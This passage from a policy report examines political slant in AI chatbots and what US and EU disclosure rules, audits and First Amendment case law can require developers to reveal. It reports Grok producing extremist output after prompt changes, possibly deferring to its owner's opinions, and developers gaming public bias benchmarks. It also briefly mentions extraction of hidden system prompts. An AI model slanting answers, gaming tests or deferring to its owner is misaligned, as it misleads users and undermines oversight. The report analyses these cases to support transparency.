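That result doesn't prove warnings are useless. The researchers did not randomly choose who would notice the bias, and they asked about it only after the conversations. Some people may have noticed it because the answers clashed with views they already held strongly. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

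People who rated their own knowledge of AI as above average seemed slightly less affected by slanted answers, and Fisher and colleagues suggest educating users. But the difference was clearest among Democrats on one kind of subject, and people who know more about AI differ from others in many ways, so their knowledge may not be the reason for it.

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues assigned labels at random in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). About 1,600 Americans read a persuasive message on a policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an AI, others saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Most people believed the labels, but the message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. A warning that the author favours one side gives readers more information than a label naming the author, so it might do more to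 reduce the message's effect.

Labels may also affect what people notice. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot associated with their own political side or the other, which either agreed or disagreed with them. Most recognised the chatbot's position, but people were least likely to do so when a chatbot from their own side disagreed with them, possibly because it did so respectfully. If a company disclosed only its chatbot's general politics, users might miss answers that leaned the other way.

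A general warning also doesn't supply the information that a slanted answer leaves out. A user who learns that a chatbot favours opponents of voter ID laws may trust its answer less, but still won't know about the Indiana ruling it omitted. A link to the other side's best case would probably help more. Even if a warning doesn't weaken an answer's influence, disclosure can be useful when it leads people to choose another chatbot or helps outsiders test this one.

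### Where the 90% figure comes from

As part of its argument that people rely on chatbots, the FTC claims that consumers accept answers "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time", as Steptoe quotes it. PPC Land reports the figure as more than 90% of *users*, which is a different claim, because people who check some answers could still accept more than 90% of them unchecked.

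The figure probably comes from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which used an AI model to mark each of 11 habits as present or absent in conversations with Claude. It found that users checked "facts and claims that matter" in 8.7% of the conversations and not in the other 91.3%.

Users did not necessarily trust Claude blindly in the 91.3% of conversations where they did not check facts. The sample covered every kind of substantial conversation, including ones with little to check, such as help designing an app. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations and pointed out missing context in 20.3%, so some were critical of the answers without checking facts.

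Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, a follow-up from September 2026, covered checks outside the chat, which the first study had missed. Of the 129 people interviewed, 51% described checking Claude's output against something external, such as a document, a colleague or another AI. That figure is probably too high for the general public, because the interviewees had all signed up for a course on using AI and were describing their own habits. Neither study was about political answers.

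Some findings do support the FTC's concern. Users visibly checked facts less often when Claude produced something like a document or an app (5.5%) than in other conversations (9.2%), perhaps because polished work looks finished. In the interviews, the most common obstacle to checking was a lack of expertise in the subject, so the people who most need to check an answer may be the least able to do so.

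### Other chatbots and other sources

ICLE, the law and economics centre that doubted whether the FTC had a case, agrees with TechFreedom that users can compare chatbots and switch. It also notes that Google quickly corrected Gemini's historical pictures after public criticism. But those errors were much easier to see than a political slant, and PYMNTS's *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration* reports that many consumers stick with the first chatbot they try.

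People have other sources of information. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, published by the Pew Research Center, that this share has risen only slightly since 2025. Of those who do get news from chatbots, 57% say they see inaccurate information at least sometimes, so many do not accept everything they read. But omissions are harder to spot than errors.

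Slanted television influenced viewers even though they could choose competing channels. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Television news covers politics constantly, however, while most conversations with a chatbot are about something else.

Other sources probably protect people most from slanted answers on subjects they hear about constantly, such as a presidential election, and much less on a local ballot measure. A voter may have no opinion about the measure, ask a chatbot and read nothing else before voting. Fisher's experiment with unfamiliar subjects suggests that a slanted answer could have a large effect in that case.

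## What disclosure rules can ask for, and what each would reveal

Disclosure could help researchers, journalists and regulators find out why a chatbot gives slanted answers. Suppose a chatbot keeps citing the ruling against North Carolina's voter ID law and never the one that upheld Indiana's. The cause could lie in the training documents, the example answers, the ratings, the behaviour rules, the system prompt or a filter. The table lists seven disclosures a law could require and how much each would reveal.

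| Disclosure | What it exposes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary | Pre-training | What the model learned from the documents, and often the example answers and ratings |
| Behaviour rules | The aims of post-training | Whether the model follows the rules |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Habits from training, and instructions that other businesses add |
| Categories of blocked output | The content filter | The filter's mistakes, and refusals learned in training |
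| Results of political-bias tests | The combined effect of all layers | Which layer caused a skew, and any subject outside the test |
| Outside audit with access to the model | Potentially every layer | Whatever the auditor doesn't examine or may not publish |
| Record of government requests | Official pressure on any layer | Unrecorded hints, and changes made to avoid trouble |

A training-data summary needs detail to be useful. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, quotes OpenAI's description of the data behind GPT-5: public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. That description would fit almost any large model. To help anyone study political skew, a summary would have to name the main sources, give their shares, and cover the example answers, which are the most likely source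 of an accidental slant.

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their behaviour rules. If a company's rules commit its chatbot to giving a fair account of both sides, critics can point out that the chatbot breaks them by leaving out the Indiana ruling, but they have to discover the omission some other way. Published rules also leave out the guidance raters receive on particular cases, unless the law requires companies to disclose that too.

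A list of blocked categories could show that a company blocks all requests for voting advice, so users would know that a stock apology reflects a policy. To show whether the filter stops one party's supporters more often, the company would also have to disclose counts of blocked requests.

Test results come closest to what users experience, but the company usually chooses the questions, the grader and the settings. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think current benchmarks are too flawed for the law to require. They cite a review of benchmarks that found missing or disputed definitions and little statistical testing. For now, they would use test results mainly to check claims that companies already make. Anthropic's 94% score for even-handedness is the sort of claim that could be checked this way.

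An outside audit could find the cause of a skew as well as the skew itself. Suppose an auditor puts 1,000 wordings of the voter ID question to several saved versions of a model. Answers mention Indiana 30% of the time after training on example answers, 4% after preference training, and still 4% with the system prompt and filter switched on. The drop came during preference training, so the auditor knows to read the ratings used there. None of the other disclosures could narrow down the cause like this. But the public would learn only what the auditor's agreement with the company allowed.

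The Oversight Board recommends a record of government requests, which would show who asked for a change. The record would include a ministry's written demand to drop a subject, but would probably miss a hint over the phone. It would also miss cases where a company avoids a subject because it expects trouble, since no one made a request.

### What Grok's published instructions revealed

xAI's Grok offers the best test of publishing system prompts. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code where anyone can see each edit and its date.

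Publication came too late to expose the May change, which users noticed because the answers were so strange. An instruction never to mention the Indiana ruling might have lasted unnoticed for months.

By July, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler", outsiders could follow the edits. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce four changes that xAI made in one week to the prompt for the version of Grok that answers questions on X:

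- On 9 July xAI deleted an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided Grok could substantiate them.
- On 12 July it added a similar line, under which answers "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated.
- On 15 July it removed a passage that encouraged dry humour and allowed vulgarity.
- The same day, it told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

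The public learned from these edits that xAI had encouraged its chatbot to make politically incorrect claims, withdrawn that encouragement during the scandal and restored a milder version three days later. xAI might not have volunteered this history, which is useful for judging its promise of a "truth-seeking" chatbot.

But few people who read the deleted line beforehand would have predicted results such as praise of Hitler, since the line called for well-substantiated claims. xAI later blamed an update to code outside the model, which it said had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. No one could have told from the prompt alone how that code, the posts and Grok's training would interact.

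The instruction about Musk has a similar limit. It suggests that xAI had seen Grok defer to its owner's opinions, or feared that it would, but the edit shows only the attempted fix. If Grok had learned to do this in training, no version of the prompt would show the cause.

A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. xAI said the May change got past its normal controls, and someone who can do that can presumably also leave the published copy unchanged. A disclosure law would therefore need penalties for publishing a false or outdated prompt, and a way for auditors to inspect the running system.

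*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on what system prompts can achieve. Some found that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers. Others found that models lose track of instructions in long conversations, enforce some rules more than others, or follow a lower-priority instruction more reliably than a higher-priority one. The review warns that rules based on prompts could give policymakers a "false sense of control".

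Several companies may write instructions for the same chatbot without seeing one another's. A disclosure law would therefore have to cover every business that adds a prompt, a much larger group than the few companies that train leading models.

System prompts are still worth publishing because they are direct evidence of what a company told its model to do. That evidence matters most for the FTC's deception theory, which concerns hidden aims. System prompts are weak evidence of what the model actually does, so a law against skew would also need tests. A dated history of edits is far more useful than a single copy. Someone who had seen only the 10 July version would not have known that the line about political incorrectness had existed.

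### The federal purchasing memo

Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI", lets companies that sell models to the government show that the models are neutral by disclosing information such as the system prompt. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turned this into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets two levels of disclosure.

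At the minimum level, an agency that wants to buy a language model must request four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of facts such as how the developer trained the model and how it scored on tests
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the order's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Of these, only the reporting channel has to mention politics. Hickok objects that the memo doesn't say how detailed a card must be. xAI released Grok 4 without a card, and Hickok found that its updated card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

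The enhanced level is optional. An agency can ask for more when the planned use justifies it, and OMB suggests that chatbots serving the public may do so. The extra information can include:

- system prompts, especially instructions for when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the types of output that filters restrict
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
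- training that took place outside the United States
- changes made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government
- controls added by a vendor that sells another developer's model

An agency that asks for all of this would learn a lot about rules, prompts and filters, but less about training data, because the memo doesn't specifically request the data's sources. Hickok considers that a serious gap, and the evidence that pre-training sets the direction of a model's political lean supports this criticism.

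The memo doesn't say which paired prompts to use, who should grade the answers or what score is good enough. One vendor could report an even-handedness score while another reported how often its model refused to answer, so an agency could not compare the two. Hickok adds that vendors test themselves. An earlier OMB memo, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat that requirement for language models.

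Neumann, Sargeant and Singh also point out that the memo mentions system prompts under training, business controls and third-party modifications, but not under evaluation. An agency can therefore read a prompt that calls for neutrality without anyone testing whether the model follows it.

The memo's item about other governments resembles a record of government requests. It would reveal changes a company made for China's regulators. Its wording also covers American states, so a vendor might have to report adjustments for Colorado's law. But it covers only changes made to comply with regulations, not those made under informal pressure from a foreign ministry or a state attorney general. The memo also doesn't cover requests from the federal government, which is the customer.

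The penalties are contractual. OMB tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment. An agency can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that a vendor could also face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that defraud the government.

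The memo exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences. Agencies must apply it to image generators only where practicable, so it barely covers the kind of error that Google's Gemini made in 2024. Crowell & Moring find this limit notable because the order had cited AI pictures that changed the race or sex of historical figures as a problem.

OMB also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights. Vendors make their disclosures to the agency, and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them. The memo expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

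### How agencies have applied it

The Department of Energy has written one of the most detailed sets of terms. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to contracting staff, includes a clause for contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase.

The clause goes further than the order, which forbids only intentional slants. Under the clause, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, even unintentionally. A slant that came from lopsided documents or raters' habits would violate it. Read literally, the clause would forbid a preference for the viewpoint that vaccines don't cause autism, although the contractor must also keep the system accurate.

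Contractors must test for ideological and demographic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and give the department a summary on request. They must check every year that the system still complies. The department can also ask for the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. The demographic tests are close to what civil-rights groups want, even though other parts of the administration have been scaling back disparate-impact enforcement.

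Of the clause's requirements, change notices best address the problem that Grok's edits exposed. Contractors must give written notice before changing the model, its training data, its safety policies or its filters in ways likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. The list doesn't name system prompts, so a contractor might argue that it can edit them without notice.

If a contractor breaks the clause, the department can demand a correction at no extra cost. If the contractor still does not comply, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future contract decisions or terminate the contract. For now, the clause does not cover the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department has not yet worked out how the policy should apply to research.

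The Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), an earlier and less detailed memo from January, requires vendors to supply enough information for staff to judge compliance with the two principles. It also tells staff to test AI products before choosing one, as far as feasible. This is useful because a buyer's own test doesn't depend on what the vendor chose to report.

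The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, changed its approach twice in 2026. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares its first two drafts. In March, GSA proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles. In June, it dropped that qualification, so contractors would have had to ensure compliance, which is hard to guarantee for a system that can answer the same question differently each time.

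Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the principles (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to keep their models accurate and objective on factual questions. They must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias.

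The final clause still gives officials a lot of power. GSA can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Contractors therefore have a lighter duty but less certainty about what could get a model suspended.

Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives 19 October 2026 as the clause's start date. GSA issued the clause as a departure from its existing regulations, so a formal rule and another round of public comment are still to come.

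These requirements may not apply to older contracts. OMB asks agencies to amend them where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend. Hickok calls this a massive loophole because most leading developers already had contracts. For example, xAI signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency. If nobody amends the deal, it will run on its original terms until about March 2027, nine months before the memo expires.

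A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation told OMB that buying Grok violates the order, citing output that included claims about South Africa and doubts about the Holocaust death toll. Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had nevertheless kept expanding Grok's use. The case shows the weakness of a disclosure rule that only the customer can enforce, because nobody else can see the documents or insist on a correction if the agency is content with the model. A single case doesn't prove, however, that officials apply the rule selectively.

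### European duties and American bills

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell to the public as well as those that sell to governments. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training and to keep technical documentation for regulators. The official template for the summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. A researcher could use the summary to see which news sites a model was trained on, but not how much each one influenced its answers.

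A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet the Act's safety duties for the most powerful models. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh explain that a company following the code writes a specification containing the model's intended principles, their order of priority, the topics the model should refuse and its system prompt. The model's evaluators receive this document and can compare the model's behaviour with the company's stated aims, which is a better use of a system prompt than M-26-04 requires.

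The code does not require companies to keep a history of prompt changes or repeat their tests after each one. An evaluator could have received Grok's prompt on 8 July 2025 and had an outdated version the next day. The code also focuses on severe risks, so a mild slant on voter ID is unlikely to get much attention.

A bipartisan group in the US House has introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), the bill would have the FTC set disclosure rules for high-impact models. Developers would have to explain where their training data came from, how they trained the model and whether they collect data from users. California's AB 2013 already requires summaries of training data.

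The House bill would give the FTC a clearer job than the agency's own proposed policy on deception does. Officials would check whether a company had supplied specified facts, without first deciding which aims are ideological. How much the public learned about political skew would depend on how the FTC defined "how models are trained". People would learn far more if companies had to describe the example answers and the guidance for raters than if they only had to say they used human feedback.

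A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would instead require audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias, including discrimination based on political affiliation. An auditor can test for that kind of discrimination fairly easily by sending the same question from a user who mentions being a Republican and from one who mentions being a Democrat, then comparing the answers. But a chatbot that gives everyone the same slanted answer would pass this test, so an audit would also need mirror-image requests, and people dispute which pairs are fair.

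California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Neither law addresses viewpoint, so a company could comply fully without disclosing how its chatbot handles questions about voter ID.

### Secrecy, gaming, cost and unread notices

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. A detailed account of training data or ratings could help a rival copy a model, and a system prompt may contain safety instructions that attackers could try to get around. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

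The argument for secrecy is weak for most system prompts. In their review, Neumann and colleagues found that researchers regularly extract hidden prompts from many models, so determined rivals and attackers can probably get them anyway. Anthropic and xAI publish theirs and still compete. A company could withhold the few lines that create a real security risk and publish the rest. The argument is much stronger for ratings and unreleased versions of a model, which an auditor could examine in confidence. A blanket exemption for trade secrets would let companies hide the stages of tuning that matter most.

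If the questions in a bias test are public, developers can also train their models to do well on them without making the models fairer elsewhere. Hickok raises this problem about OMB's reliance on vendors' own scores. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. GSA's June draft would have allowed the government to run unannounced tests with undisclosed benchmarks, which it would have had to reveal only if it acted against a contractor for bias.

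Secret government tests would make it harder for developers to prepare for the questions, but an official could choose pairs that a disliked company was likely to fail, and the company might soften its model's answers just in case. An independent tester could avoid much of this by writing new questions for each round and publishing them afterwards. Developers couldn't prepare for the exact questions, and the public could still judge whether the questions had been fair.

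Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed parts of GSA's June draft but asked for lighter compliance burdens and a phased timetable. PSC (2026) also called some duties unworkable for developers who release their models' weights for anyone to use. These developers may not know that a contractor has built their model into a federal product.

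Hickok replies that the risks to people's rights justify the extra work, and that more than 20 public purchasing officials interviewed on the subject all wanted meaningful transparency and robust evaluation. But those officials would not pay the vendors' costs. A better reply is that some disclosures cost far less than others. System prompts and behaviour rules already exist, so publishing them costs almost nothing. Anthropic's test of 1,350 pairs needs only 2,700 answers and a grader, which a company with millions of users can easily afford. An audit with access to several versions of a model takes skilled people much longer, so it makes sense to require one only from the largest developers.

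Finally, most users may never read what companies disclose. In a survey by Neumann and colleagues, 89% of participants wanted at least some transparency about system prompts (68% definitely, and 21% in certain situations). Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite the 89% as strong public support. Only 27% of participants wanted to see full prompts, while 23% preferred summaries.

The survey had just 109 participants. About nine in ten used AI at least weekly, and only 12% had been completely unaware that system prompts exist. The survey is decent evidence that interested users like the idea, but weak evidence of what the general public thinks and no evidence of how many people would read a published prompt. Participants had at least considered the drawbacks, since 73% accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks.

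Disclosure can work even if ordinary users ignore it, because journalists, researchers and rival companies read the documents and report what they find. Few of Grok's users would have read the edits to its prompt on GitHub, but anyone could learn about them from someone who had. Users may still need something shorter. In the survey, 60% wanted information about the prompt when they first used a chatbot, and 55% wanted it when the company changed the prompt. A brief notice at those moments, with a link to the full text and its history, would serve both ordinary users and the people who study the documents.

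## What the US Constitution lets governments compel developers to disclose

A developer that doesn't want to publish its system prompts or test results can argue that the First Amendment protects its silence. The Supreme Court treats the right not to speak as part of freedom of speech, and a law that orders a company to publish something controls part of what it says. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) cites rulings that extend this protection to facts as well as opinions, and to businesses as well as individuals.

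The law still routinely requires companies to publish facts, such as the ingredients on food labels. Courts allow this because they protect advertising and similar speech mainly for the information it gives customers. A seller therefore has a much weaker claim to hide a product's ingredients than a citizen has to keep a political opinion private. Lawsuits over AI disclosure are largely about whether a given requirement is more like listing ingredients or revealing a political opinion.

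### Three standards of review

Courts use three standards for laws of this kind, and the outcome often depends on which one they apply. The table follows Sokhansanj and Arnold's account.

| Standard | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | Laws rarely survive |
| *Central Hudson* test | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Laws can survive, but courts look closely |
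| *Zauderer* test | The information is purely factual and uncontroversial, and the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to a law that tells a speaker what to say. The two easier tests apply only to commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale. They are named after Supreme Court cases from the 1980s. *Central Hudson* concerned limits on a power company's advertising. In *Zauderer*, the Court upheld a rule for lawyers who advertised that they charged a fee only if they won. The rule required them to say whether clients who lost would still owe court costs.

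Courts disagree about how broadly *Zauderer* applies. Some apply it to any factual disclosure about a product, whatever the government's reason. Others treat it as an exception and apply *Central Hudson* to disclosures that don't qualify. A minority of judges would use it only to correct misleading advertising, as in the original case. On that view, a company that had never advertised its training data could object more strongly to a law requiring it to describe that data.

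### How controversial subjects lose the lenient test

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court gave much more weight to the word "uncontroversial" in the *Zauderer* test. A California law required some crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to notify clients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. California argued that this was a factual disclosure, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

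The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went further in 2024. A California law required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. X Corp., then the owner of the social network X, sued. The lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court ruled that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

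The judges objected to the reports because a company could not write them without revealing its opinions. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes one of their examples, whether a platform treats posts about election fraud as misinformation. The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might count as commercial speech, but the state asked companies to restate those policies in the state's own politically loaded categories.

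Other rulings differ somewhat on which disclosures governments can require. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring phone shops to warn customers about carrying a phone in a pocket, since the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. But courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. The Ninth Circuit also blocked another California law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children, because companies had to give opinions about what was harmful.

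Sokhansanj and Arnold see an informal pattern in these cases. Judges tend to accept rules that make a company tell customers how its product works, and distrust rules that make it criticise the product or adopt the government's judgment. A Ninth Circuit ruling of November 2026 roughly fits this pattern. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The blocked reports probably involve more estimation and judgment.

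### What California asks of AI developers

The leading test for AI is *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's law on training data, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. The law covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022, but exempts some, including military systems made available only to the federal government and systems used only for security.

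The law lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how much data they contain and what types, and when the developer collected the data. The developer must also say whether the datasets include personal information or copyrighted work, whether it bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them and why, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated for the purpose.

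AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. It also doesn't define how detailed a summary must be. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, and that OpenAI's was particularly general. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, says that xAI has published broad categories too.

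### xAI's claims and the first ruling

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It made three claims:

- The law forces it to speak, and does so because California dislikes certain viewpoints in training data.
- Publishing its trade secrets would destroy their value, so the state would be taking its property without payment.
- The law is too vague, since it leaves terms such as "dataset" undefined.

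On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of the order. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which model to use or trust. Someone with a medical question, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

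xAI argued that the law was really aimed at political bias. It quoted a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but Bernal pointed out that the phrase came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from any legislator or the law itself. As Sokhansanj and Arnold emphasise, he also observed that nothing in the law requires disclosures about bias or tries to steer what a model says. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias, he wrote, but they are entitled to do that.

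This reasoning helps California defend AB 2013, but a law aimed at political bias would be harder to defend. A legislature that ordered developers to explain their chatbots' political leanings could not argue that its law has nothing to do with viewpoint.

Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, which would normally have led him to apply *Zauderer*. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Even under the stricter test, he thought it implausible that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. But he left open whether they were useful enough, or whether California was asking for more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to.

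A training-data law could fail the *Central Hudson* test by requiring too little disclosure or too much. A summary as general as "public information from the internet" reveals so little that a judge might doubt that requiring it directly advances any interest. Requiring a list of every source, with its share of the total, might go further than necessary.

Requiring more detail would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim. According to Sokhansanj, that claim depends partly on whether a company could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information, and AB 2013 covers models that companies released before the law existed. But if California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal anything valuable. SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks, avoids much of this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets.

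### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591), which heard arguments on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeals court decides.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. In its brief to the Supreme Court in a related case, it argued that commercial speech covers only speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction", and that *Zauderer* applies only to misleading advertising. A company that is saying nothing has not advertised anything. xAI described its choice of training data as its "secret sauce", and warned that under a looser definition a state could make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work.

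California replies that the summaries are factual product information and should face a more lenient legal test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and organisations, compares them to ingredient lists. It points out that the ruling xAI quotes says only that commercial speech is "usually defined" in that narrow way. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit expressly held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures required for purposes other than preventing deception. If a company's wish to stay silent were enough to defeat a disclosure requirement, no food producer would have to disclose saturated fat.

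The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, also sides with California. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief, which asks the court to apply a relaxed standard of review to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. The institute argues that a few large companies control what people know about systems that shape public debate, and that disclosure helps users as citizens as well as customers. AB 2013 would survive under that standard because it informs users and doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

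California has the stronger argument under existing Ninth Circuit precedent, since AB 2013 asks for facts and lets each company describe them in its own words. xAI's strongest point is that any disclosure reduces the gap between what a company knows and what its customers know, so if closing that gap is reason enough, a state could demand almost anything. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power would end. A good answer would tie each required disclosure to a decision that customers make, as Bernal did with medical data.

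California also has to be careful how it describes the benefits. Popular AI reports that the state told the appeals court the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from. That is true, and one of the main reasons a researcher would want them, but making this argument brings the law a little closer to the political subjects that caused the social media reporting requirement to fail in court.

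The Supreme Court may change the rules. Bernal relied on a 2025 decision in which a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report how they set prices. The panel applied the *Central Hudson* test and treated the reports as commercial speech because they gave product-specific economic information. The drug industry's trade association asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and xAI filed its brief in support. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views, which it does for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*).

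A broad win for xAI in either court could endanger many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among them. A spokesperson for one of the groups supporting California told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low", but that a win would have large consequences.

### From system prompts to confessions of bias

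Under current law, a duty to publish an existing system prompt is probably the easiest disclosure requirement to defend. If a prompt told a chatbot never to mention the Indiana ruling on voter ID, the developer would have to publish that line but would not have to explain it, defend it or call it biased. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think such a law may survive for this reason, even if the prompt itself is protected speech. The Ninth Circuit's more favourable view of requiring disclosure of existing moderation policies supports their position.

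A developer could still object. In the X Corp. case, the court also said that writing a belief into a policy doesn't turn it into commercial speech. xAI could say the same of its instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims. A prompt would also fall outside xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech because it is written for a model, not a customer. A legislature would do best to require disclosure of whole prompts, whatever their subject, with an exception for genuine security risks, because a law that covered only instructions about race or elections would look much more like California's failed categories.

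A requirement to report a score on a named test is harder to defend. "This model scored 90% on this test, with these settings" is a fact, but the Ninth Circuit doesn't accept statements that are literally true but misleading. The same model can score well on one test of balance and poorly on another, so either score alone could mislead. A government that chose the test would also be endorsing its designers' view of which requests are mirror images. The three groups expect First Amendment problems if the law required such scores today, though they think better benchmarks might eventually qualify.

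A narrower rule would be safer. If a company advertises a score for political balance, the law could require it to publish the questions, grader and settings used to produce the score. This would resemble the original *Zauderer* case, because the company would have chosen to make the claim and the extra facts would keep the claim from misleading people.

A law requiring developers to assess their own chatbots' political bias would probably face strict scrutiny. To say how biased its chatbot is on voter ID, a developer must first decide what an unbiased answer looks like, which is itself a political opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold give assessments of possible bias as their example of a disclosure requirement that is hard to defend, and the rulings on social media and children's safety support the same conclusion. The government would also have difficulty justifying the law as a way to make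 chatbots more balanced, because the Supreme Court rejected balancing private speech as a legitimate aim in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

Audits of hiring software are easier to defend. They report a number, the selection ratio, under a law about how employers treat applicants. The three groups note that courts may review disclosures leniently when they are part of a broader system of regulation that isn't mainly about speech. An audit of how a chatbot discusses elections isn't part of such a system.

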